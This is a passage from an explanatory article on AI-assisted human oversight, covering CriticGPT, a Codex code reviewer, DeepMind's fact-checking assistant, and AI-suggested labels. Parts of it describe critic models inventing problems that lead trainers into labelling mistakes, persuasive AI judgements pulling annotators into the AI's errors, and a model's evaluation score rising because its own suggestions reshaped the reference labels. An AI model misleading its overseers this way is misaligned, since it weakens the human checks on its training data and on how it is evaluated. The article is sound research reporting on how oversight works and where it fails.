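| Contractor alone | Fewest | Lowest | Fewest |
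| CriticGPT alone | Substantially more than contractors | Substantially higher than contractors | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

The contractors helped the team mainly by removing false alarms. They didn't make the critiques more complete than CriticGPT's own. But a developer couldn't have got the same result by adjusting the search, because no setting let the models match the teams' completeness with as few false claims.

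McAleese and colleagues think contractors working alone missed so much mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the inserted bugs were very hard to find. The researchers think that better reviewers certainly exist and that some of them could outperform the models. The results therefore apply to the contractors OpenAI used and don't show the limits of human ability.

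Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, but 62.8% of the time on natural errors. On natural errors, they preferred critiques from teams of contractors and CriticGPT to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean no difference.

The 63% figure is easy to misquote because two different comparisons gave almost the same result. CriticGPT's critiques also beat ordinary ChatGPT's on natural errors 62.7% of the time, which OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports as 63%.

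The 63% result on natural errors is a better guide to what a critic would add than the 80% result on inserted bugs. Natural errors are closer to an annotator's real work, and CriticGPT had an advantage on inserted bugs because most of its training examples contained them. But the natural errors are also a biased sample, because a person had already caught every one. They leave out the errors that annotators miss, where a critic would be most useful.

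### Answers that annotators had rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues looked for missed errors by running CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code, so they were unlike anything in the critic's training. Whenever the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

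The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the check without critiques wasn't restricted to such answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. Suppose annotators rated 1,000 answers "flawless" and the critic reported problems in 250. If reviewers downgraded 24% of those, they would downgrade 60 answers, or 6% of the original 1,000, which is no more than a second annotator would downgrade without help. If the critic had reported problems in 500 answers, reviewers would downgrade 120, or 12%. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many answers the critic flagged, so either is possible.

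Even in the less favourable case, reviewers using the critic would have reread 250 answers instead of 1,000. The researchers found they could narrow the search further by starting with the critiques their reward model scored highest, which raised the chance of finding a real problem and lowered the rate of invented ones.

The reviewers had also read an argument against the answer before they rated it. Some may have noticed a real error only because of the critique. Others may have accepted a false claim, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing problems that the model invented. A fairer test would have some reviewers rate the flagged answers with the critique and others without it, then check the disputed answers against an independent reference to see which group was right.

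The audit does show that "flawless" was an unreliable label. The 6% figure alone means that a second annotator sometimes found a serious fault in an answer the first had considered perfect.

### Whether critiques improve preference labels

Nearly all of these tests measured the quality of the critiques. An annotator's job is to choose the better answer, and a more complete list of faults doesn't guarantee a better choice. A critic that finds three small problems in one answer but misses a fatal one in the other could lead the annotator to choose the worse answer.

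In one experiment, McAleese and colleagues directly tested whether critiques help contractors choose between two solutions, and called the results "broadly negative". They took hard competitive programming problems and paired a solution that passed the official tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Seeing a critique of each solution improved their choices only slightly, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

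The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage. ChatGPT rarely solved such hard problems, so they had to generate many solutions to find one that passed, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. A stronger critic might well do better, but this one didn't clearly help in the paper's only experiment that both resembles preference labelling and has definite correct answers.

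OpenAI didn't train a chatbot on labels from assisted contractors for the study. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal test would compare models trained on labels made with and without critiques, but they considered this too expensive and assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to better training data. They say the assumption might fail because critics could introduce consistent biases into the labels, which harm a reward model more than random mistakes do. CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in the study also started from the same partly trained model, so the critic may be more likely to overlook the mistakes that ChatGPT tends to make.

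The tests used code that was short by current standards. The critic saw one block of code at a time and couldn't look through other files. The researchers didn't study bugs whose causes are spread over many parts of a program.

### What later work has found

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was beginning to bring similar models into its labelling process. Its most detailed later account, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), describes a reviewer built into OpenAI's coding system, Codex, for software developers rather than labellers. They write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can search a project's whole codebase and run the code, which helped it find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

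Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs so that developers would trust the comments it did make. They want each comment to have a high value of:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

The first term is the chance that the comment is right multiplied by the benefit if it is. The others subtract the effort of checking the comment and the expected harm from a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 18 − 10 − 4 = 4 minutes on average. At a 40% chance, it is worth 12 − 10 − 6 = −4 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out.

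For automated checks during training, the same researchers prefer the opposite balance, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer errors, because no one has to read the extra reports. A critic for annotators is harder to balance because its output affects training, where a missed error matters a great deal, but a person has to read every comment first.

Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, although developers may also make a change simply because they received a comment. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer struggled to tell whether a comment on somebody else's code was correct. Trębacz described dismissing comments as wrong and discovering only after an hour's work that they were right. Annotators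 also judge code that isn't their own, and some have only a few minutes to do it. Trębacz added that people at OpenAI were already starting to rely on the reviewer to verify their code.

Independent experiments suggest that a supplied critique changes where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of small programs with inserted problems. Some started with a review by GPT-4 and others with nothing. They found a median of 50% of the inserted problems either way. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of these problems on average, so developers who received them added very few of their own. They kept 89% of GPT-4's comments, concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, and saved no time. The extra issues they reported were mostly minor.

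GPT-4 was not specially trained as a critic in that study, which may explain why it helped less than CriticGPT. When Tufano and colleagues supplied reviews that identified every inserted problem, developers usually kept all of those findings, so the quality of the result depended largely on the quality of the assistance. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after developers have submitted their own comments, much as the *WhoSaidIt* project did with its model's labels.

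Professional translators did better at catching errors the AI had missed. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) asked translators to mark errors in German translations. For some of the translators, GPT-4 had marked suspected errors in advance. The researchers also planted errors that the AI left unmarked. Translators with AI assistance marked 71% of these, and those without it marked 56%. However, the planted errors could be glaring. One example replaced the end of a sentence about a postponed meeting with "squirrels are never", and people who notice such nonsense may still miss subtle mistakes.

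The suggestions also left the translators with more than three times as many marked errors per passage, lowered their average score from 81.8 to 76.7 out of 100, and made them agree with one another more. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, mainly because the AI had supplied so many of the marks. The time per passage fell only from 58 seconds to 52.

Results are also mixed when researchers measure whether people reach the right answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. The participants could talk to the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. The arguments gave no overall advantage, but they improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's longer answers online, some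 with the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the incorrect ones, after their research.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results with 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as annotators. Working alone, they answered 43.75% of hard mathematics questions correctly. This rose to 68.75% when they saw two answers from a large Qwen model, which was right 63.28% of the time, and to 70.31% when they also saw two critiques by the same model. Most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. Across two subjects and two model sizes, adding the critiques changed people's accuracy by between −3 and +8 percentage points.

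Wen and colleagues also left out every question that the model always answered correctly or always got wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would resist a mistake that the model makes every time, and the model's critiques are probably least reliable on those questions.

The closest later evidence on the labels themselves comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models on preference data curated by people and language models together. It reports two agreement rates for each way of labelling. People without language-model tools reached 81% and 76%. People and models together reached 87% and 77%, and then 93% and 84% when they could also consult similar examples retrieved by the system, so most of the advantage on the second measure appeared only with those examples. Reward models trained on carefully checked data of this kind performed substantially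 better on standard tests. But the project combined several changes to the labelling process, so its results don't show how much a critique alone would improve a reward model, or whether it would add its own bias.

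## Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant for annotators

Google DeepMind tested AI help on a narrower task than code review. Annotators judged whether a single sentence from a chatbot's answer was true. CriticGPT gives people the model's opinion of an answer, whereas DeepMind varied how much of its model's opinion annotators saw, from search results alone to a full verdict with a confidence score.

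*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that labels became more accurate when people judged only the sentences the AI was unsure about. At first, they did even better when they saw the evidence the AI had found but not its conclusions. This benefit disappeared in a later round, after the annotators had improved at the task.

### How the assistant checks a sentence

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when Google still called it Bard. One typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The annotator sees the whole answer and so can tell that "these elements" are phosphorus and nitrogen.

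To build the assistant, the researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks that skilled annotators had written. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, and a program verifies that they match the search results word for word.
4. It explains what the evidence implies for each claim and rates the claim.
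5. It rates the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

The researchers ran this process 50 times for each sentence and discarded the runs that broke the formatting rules, which left an average of about 33. The most common rating became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that gave this rating became its confidence. If 24 of 33 runs rate a sentence accurate, for example, the confidence is 0.73. It can't fall below 0.5 because the AI chose between only two ratings. Sentences with higher confidence scores were more likely to have a correct rating, which is essential for using the scores to decide who labels each sentence.

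The annotators came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The researchers selected them for general competence but not for skill in fact-checking. In the first round, 475 people rated the sentences without help from the assistant, though they could search the web. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings. Individual ratings matched the reference answers 75.1% of the time, the majority rating did so 80.6% of the time, and the AI did so 87.7% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI.)

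### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The AI's mistakes were concentrated among the sentences on which its runs disagreed. A developer looking only at these totals would miss this and use the AI without the annotators. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority of the annotators. The annotators were also less accurate on these sentences than on the rest, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's.

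Jain and colleagues therefore used the human majority for these 280 sentences and the AI's rating for the other 1,638. The accuracy of the combined labels is:

AI accuracy + share sent to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those sentences)

= 0.877 + (280 / 1,918) × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 0.893

The AI alone gets about 1,682 sentences right, including 169 of the uncertain ones. People get about 200 of the uncertain ones right, so using their answers for those sentences raises the total to about 1,713, or 89.3%, and reduces the number of errors from 236 to 205.

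The formula also shows why the gain is small. People are nearly 11 points better than the AI on the sentences they receive, but they receive only 15% of all sentences. If the researchers sent them more, the added sentences would soon include many on which the AI is better.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the highest combined accuracy on these same sentences, and they had no separate set to test it on, which probably inflates the result a little. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and new annotations in a later round again gave a higher total at 0.62. The threshold remains untested on new sentences.

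### Nine versions of the assistant

The next question was whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. It was not obvious that it could, since the assistant was less accurate than those people on the 280 sentences.

Jain and colleagues divided annotators into ten groups of about 72 people, with nobody in more than one group. One group worked unaided. The others saw different parts of the assistant's output:

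- **Search results** are the queries the AI used, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
- **Evidence** is the list of quotations the AI selected from those results. Annotators who saw the evidence always saw the search results too.
- **Reasoning** is the list of claims in the sentence, with an explanation of how the evidence bears on each.
- **Judgements** are the AI's ratings, either of the whole sentence alone or of each claim as well.
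- **Confidence** is the AI's score, which annotators saw as a percentage and as low, medium or high.

One group saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one containing an argument that the sentence was accurate and the other an argument that it was inaccurate. The researchers call this a debate. All the assisted groups also saw warnings that the information could be misleading.

The table gives the results for the 280 uncertain sentences, split by whether the AI's own rating was right. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from the unaided group.

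| What annotators saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Overall judgement | Better | No clear change |
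| Overall judgement and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Some entries marked "no clear change" came close to showing one. Annotators who saw only the overall judgement, or reasoning without a judgement, also did somewhat worse when the AI was wrong, and the strongest of these results narrowly missed statistical significance.

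Evidence was the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. This was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and its p-value was 0.023. If no form of help had any effect, at least one of nine independent comparisons would produce a p-value that low nearly a fifth of the time. A figure caption in the paper also gives the unaided group's accuracy as 69.3% rather than 67.3%, which would shrink the benefit from six points to four. The result is promising, but this round alone doesn't establish that evidence improves accuracy.

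The debate's failure may be weak evidence about debate in general. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and annotators had to read twice as much text as in the next longest version. They were about as accurate as unaided annotators whether the AI was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the AI.

All nine versions of the assistant made annotators slower. Search results alone slowed them most, perhaps because annotators with no other help read the results carefully.

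### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), had already warned of the main danger, that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues measured this in two ways.

Over-reliance is how much less accurate assisted annotators are than unaided ones on sentences the AI gets wrong. Under-reliance is how often assisted annotators give the wrong rating on sentences the AI gets right. An annotator who copied every AI judgement would have no under-reliance but would repeat all of the AI's mistakes.

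The effect of an assistant on overall accuracy depends on both. If a is the share of items on which the AI is right, the change is:

a × (change when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (change when the AI is wrong)

For the evidence display this is 0.605 × 8.0 + 0.395 × 2.5, or about 5.8 percentage points, which matches the reported rise apart from rounding. Annotators who saw evidence, reasoning and judgements improved much more when the AI was right, by nearly 15 points. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies that they were right on about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% for the unaided group. This drop offset most of their gain on the sentences the AI got right.

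The best display therefore depends on which sentences people receive. The AI gets 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences right. If the same gains and losses applied to all of them, the display with judgements would raise human accuracy by about 11 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people already do better on easy sentences. A developer who tested the displays on a typical sample might still choose the one with judgements, then use it on the uncertain sentences, where it is least suitable.

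The researchers acknowledge a gap in how they measured over-reliance. They classed the AI as wrong on a sentence if its final rating was wrong, but it can find good evidence and still rate the sentence incorrectly. This may be why annotators who saw only the evidence did no worse on those sentences. "Under-reliance" is also an odd term for people who never saw the AI's rating and so couldn't have followed it.

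The researchers offered annotators double their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's judgements still did significantly worse than unaided annotators when the AI was wrong.

### What changed with practice

To measure the combined effect of evidence and routing, the researchers needed enough ratings of each sentence to take a majority. They ran a third round in which 264 people saw the evidence display. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, and the majority was right on 84.5%. Putting this majority into the routing formula gives:

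0.877 + (280 / 1,918) × (0.845 − 0.605) ≈ 0.912

The paper reports 91.3%, and the small difference comes from rounding. Unaided annotators reached 89.3%, so showing people the evidence appears to add two percentage points.

However, the unaided ratings came from the first round and the assisted ones from the third. Jain and colleagues opened the third round to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the annotators may have had more practice, and some may have seen the same sentences. The researchers suggest that practice could help explain the high accuracy.

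A fourth round provides a better comparison because it tested annotators with and without assistance at the same time. By then, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Some had done fact-checking tasks for other teams in the meantime.

| Round | Assistance | Individuals on the 280 sentences | Combined accuracy with routing | Ratings per sentence |
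|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Not reported | 89.3% | About 5.5 |
| Second | None | 67.3% | Too few ratings for a majority | – |
| Second | Evidence | 73.3% | Too few ratings for a majority | – |
| Third | Evidence | 75.1% | 91.3% | Capped to match the first round |
| Fourth | None | 74.1% | 90.3% | About 3.6 |
| Fourth | Evidence | Not reported | 90.5% | About 3.6 |
| Fourth | Everything, including confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% | About 3.6 |

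With annotators who had seen no evidence from the assistant, combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.3% between the first and fourth rounds, half of the two-point increase. In the second round, evidence raised individual accuracy by six points among annotators working at the same time. Six points on 15% of the sentences add about 0.9 points to combined accuracy. A reasonable guess is that evidence and practice each account for about half of the increase.

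Practice could account for more than that, because the fourth round had fewer ratings per sentence, and majority votes are usually more accurate with more ratings. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mismatch in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a follow-up project that Jain also led. On one dataset, their unaided group had 7.26 responses per question and the assisted groups had about 3.15. This difference alone falsely made assistance appear harmful until the researchers removed the extra responses. In the DeepMind study, unaided individuals in the fourth round were only one point less accurate than assisted individuals in the third. With as many ratings per sentence as in the third round, their majority vote might also have come close to 91.3%.

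Evidence made no significant difference for the more skilled annotators in the fourth round, and the fullest display lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The same display had not reduced overall accuracy in the second round. People who are better at the task can lose more accuracy when they follow a mistaken assistant.

The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, but they compared groups rather than tracking the same individuals. If weaker annotators were less likely to return, the average would have risen even if nobody learned anything. Either way, a developer can't test an assistant once and assume the result will still hold for the same workforce months later.

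Routing produced more consistent gains than assistance. With unaided annotators, it outperformed the AI alone in both the first and fourth rounds, although both rounds used the same sentences and AI confidence scores.

### When people and AI outperform both

Combinations of people and AI don't usually beat the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

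People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In one experiment from the review, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another with the same design, where the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

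This helps explain the DeepMind result. The AI was better than the annotators across all the sentences, which is the unfavourable case. Routing gave the annotators a subset on which they were better and left the rest to the AI. Annotators who rated every sentence never matched the AI, even with assistance.

The same pattern appears with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. Crowd workers, the group most like Prolific annotators, benefited less than other participants. These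 comparisons between experiments can't show what caused the differences, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

Attempts to repeat DeepMind's success on other tasks have mostly failed. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing on questions about specialist knowledge, long texts, deception and other subjects. They chose their thresholds on one set of questions and tested them on another. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying them. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

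Shi and colleagues found a larger potential gain from choosing between human and AI judgements, but were no better at achieving it. They collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Unaided majorities were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time. But the best rule for choosing between them in each of 260 set-ups did slightly worse, on average, than using only the better of the two. The researchers deliberately picked datasets on which AI models made many mistakes, so the potential gain is probably smaller on ordinary work.

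Their assistants also made people worse at catching the AI's errors. In one version, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short argument for each but no confidence scores. On items Sonnet had got wrong, annotators using this version were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for annotators working alone. With an assistant that broke each task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers, accuracy on these items fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers couldn't confirm that they had assigned people to the groups at random, so some of the difference may reflect who was in each group.

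The three suggested answers reduced accuracy most, by 26.3 points, on questions that people could answer with a web search. The assistant that wrote them had no access to search. It gave annotators conclusions without evidence, whereas the display that worked for DeepMind showed only the evidence.

Other fact-checking experiments also support showing people evidence rather than explanations. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested both with 80 crowd workers, who relied too heavily on a model's explanations when these were wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those who saw extracts were faster than those who had the full text and about as accurate. People given a model's explanation were also fast, but they trusted it too much and made more mistakes. The 208 crowd workers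 in *Show me the evidence* (2026) overwhelmingly named evidence as their most useful source, whether or not the AI's advice was right.

But explanations can work well when there is nothing to look up. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants who saw a model's explanations answered 72.5% correctly, while the model alone scored 60% and people who saw only its answers scored 48.5%. Those with explanations also recovered from the model's errors most often, though still less than half the time. Readers can check each step of a logical argument against the question itself, without the outside source they would need to check a factual claim.

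### From checking facts to comparing answers

The DeepMind researchers chose fact-checking partly because it is easier to score. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) said that the ground truth for fact-checking is "arguably more objective than preference or quality judgments". Most preference labels involve those less objective judgements.

The reference answers for the facts were themselves human judgements. Three annotators specially trained in fact-checking rated each sentence, and the majority rating became the reference answer. The researchers removed any sentence that any annotator thought needed no assessment. They also reviewed some of the reference answers and found them very accurate. But the results depend most on the 280 sentences that were difficult for the AI, and trained people are probably also more likely to err on those.

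A few errors in the reference answers could change the conclusion. In the first round, the human majority got about 30 more of these sentences right than the AI did. If a reference answer is wrong and the Prolific annotators made the same mistake but the AI didn't, correcting it lowers the human score by one and raises the AI's by one. Fifteen such errors, about 5% of the 280 sentences, would eliminate the lead. The two groups of people might well share mistakes, for example because they found the same misleading web page. Errors that the AI shared but the Prolific annotators didn't would increase the lead, and nobody has measured how common either kind is.

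The labels were also simpler than preferences. Annotators could mark a sentence as unsupported or disputed, but the researchers counted both as inaccurate, so each sentence had only two possible scores. Someone comparing two chatbot answers may have to weigh a factual error in one against a cold tone in the other. An evidence display with quotations from the web would help them confirm the error, but not decide how much it should matter.

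Shi and colleagues also tested preferences directly, using 800 pairs of chatbot replies. The reference answer for each pair was the choice made by the person in the original conversation. On the pairs set aside for testing, the majority vote of annotators matched that choice 46.1% of the time without assistance, 50.2% with suggested answers, and 44.7% with the assistant that broke up the task. All three results are close to chance, partly because the annotators didn't see the earlier conversation.

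In one pair, the user asked whether any studies had found harmful effects of music on hormones. The two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a film, and the other had a generic introduction and conclusion. The user and all three unaided annotators preferred the reply that mentioned the film. Sonnet, which had not seen the earlier conversation, favoured the generic reply because the question about the film seemed "out of place without prior context". The three annotators who read Sonnet's suggestions had not seen that conversation either, and all of them agreed with Sonnet.

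## AI-suggested labels on questions with no single right answer

Google DeepMind could count how often its assistant misled people because each sentence had a reference answer. Many labelling tasks have no such answer. Researchers can still compare annotators who see an assistant's suggestions with annotators who don't to find out whether the suggestions change the labels, but it is harder to tell whether the change is an improvement.

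*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment that compared labels made with and without AI suggestions, using 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance. Annotators adopted most of the suggestions, and the models that made them scored much better against the AI-assisted labels than against the unassisted ones.

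### Suggested labels for community conversations

The texts were excerpts from small-group conversations, 200 from New York and 200 from Boston. The New York groups discussed COVID-19 vaccines and the support they had received during the pandemic. The Boston groups discussed problems in marginalised communities before the 2021 mayoral election. For the New York excerpts, annotators ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, using definitions that community workers had written.

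Applying the labels takes some interpretation. In one excerpt, the speaker praises a place called Phipps for its children's activities and adds that "you get jobs" there. The suggested label was "Employers", which covers workplaces as a factor in health decisions. The excerpt doesn't mention health decisions, so an annotator could reasonably reject the suggestion.

Five people labelled each excerpt in each version of the task, and nobody worked on more than one version. One group had no suggestions. A second saw GPT-4's labels listed under the excerpt as "Suggested tags", and a third saw them as "Suggested tags from AI". A fourth got a form with GPT-4's labels already highlighted. A fifth saw a list of labels from Llama 3.1. The Boston excerpts had only a group without suggestions and a group that saw GPT-4's list.

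The researchers had expected suggestions to save time but found no saving. In New York, unaided annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with suggestions averaged from 66 seconds (pre-highlighted labels) to 91 seconds (Llama's list). In Boston, the averages were 72 seconds without suggestions and 84 with them. Annotators who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which could plausibly explain most of the 12-second gap for pre-highlighted labels, but probably not the 37-second gap for Llama's list.

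Suggestions did make people more confident. On the New York excerpts, every assisted group rated its understanding of the task and of the community higher than the unaided group did. Each annotator also answered two check questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed. Annotators failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between groups. People with suggestions were apparently still reading the texts, but the check questions were too easy to test whether they understood the disputed labels any better.

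### How closely annotators followed the model

The researchers gave an excerpt a label if at least three of its five annotators chose it, and they also tried stricter rules. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the New York groups applied under each rule. Each range covers the three ways of showing suggestions.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
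|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Pre-highlighting produced the highest rate of unanimous acceptance. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference, since the results for all three versions were within six percentage points of one another under the three-person rule.

The suggestions also changed how often New Yorkers appeared to base health decisions on data. Unaided groups applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions. Groups that saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19, which put it level with wanting to get back to normal. Depending on which set of labels it used, a health department could draw quite different conclusions about what persuades people to get vaccinated.

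According to an appendix, GPT-4 applied this label to only 12 excerpts. If that count is right, annotators applied it to at least seven excerpts for which GPT-4 hadn't suggested it. Chance differences between groups may explain some of these, but seeing the label suggested for other excerpts may also have reminded annotators of it or taught them a broader meaning. In that case, a developer couldn't remove the model's influence just by discarding the labels that match its suggestions.

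Other details of the form can affect labels. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) found that people labelled hate speech differently when the questions were split across two screens. It also found that people corrected supposed AI suggestions less often when they had to supply the right value themselves. A related paper, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), used a task with correct answers, based on tables of emissions data, and found that people who viewed AI favourably left more errors uncorrected.

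### How a model can raise its own score

Researchers also use human labels as a reference for grading models. For labels like these, they often use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference labels that the model found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either measure is low. It can rise without any improvement in the model, as an invented example shows:

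1. A model applies a label to 20 excerpts.
2. Unaided annotators apply it to 10 excerpts, 5 of which the model also chose. Against this reference, the model's precision is 5/20 = 0.25, its recall is 5/10 = 0.50, and its F1 is 0.33.
3. A second group sees the model's labels first. These annotators accept 16 of the 20 and add 2 of their own, for a total of 18.
4. The researchers use these 18 labels as the new reference. The model's precision is now 16/20 = 0.80, its recall is 16/18 = 0.89, and its F1 is 0.84.

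The model produced the same 20 labels both times. Its score rose because its suggestions had changed the reference.

In the MIT experiment, GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 New York labels was 0.47 against the unaided reference and 0.79 against the reference that annotators made with its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The largest increase was GPT-4's on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. On a label for remarks about life after the pandemic, GPT-4 already agreed closely with unaided annotators, and it scored 0.81 against both references.

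These increases don't prove that the assisted labels were worse. Unaided annotators had shown only low or moderate agreement in the earlier trial, and the MIT researchers say newcomers may learn a complex task from the suggestions. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have applied some labels with a different meaning than people did, and that annotators then adopted that meaning. The two models' labels matched each other (average F1 of 0.62) better than either model's labels matched the unaided annotators'. Both models may have misread the definitions in the same way, or both may have followed them more closely than busy crowd workers did. Comparing all the labels with those of the community workers who wrote the definitions could help show which explanation is right.

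A developer can avoid the circular score by testing models only against labels from people who saw no suggestions. The same precaution applies to preference data. If annotators use the same assistant to produce both the training and test data for a reward model, the reward model can score well by learning the assistant's preferences.

### Whether annotators have preferences to record

Preference labels may also be vulnerable to this problem, even though they record annotators' own opinions, which annotators can hardly be wrong about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many such labels don't reflect a settled opinion. They draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question when asked again months later. Psychologists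 have since found that people often work out a preference only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from somebody who has no real opinion on the matter.
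- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot, and that could easily have come out differently.
- A measurement artifact results from a problem with the task, such as an annotator misreading it.
- A genuine preference stays reasonably stable over time and across different wordings.

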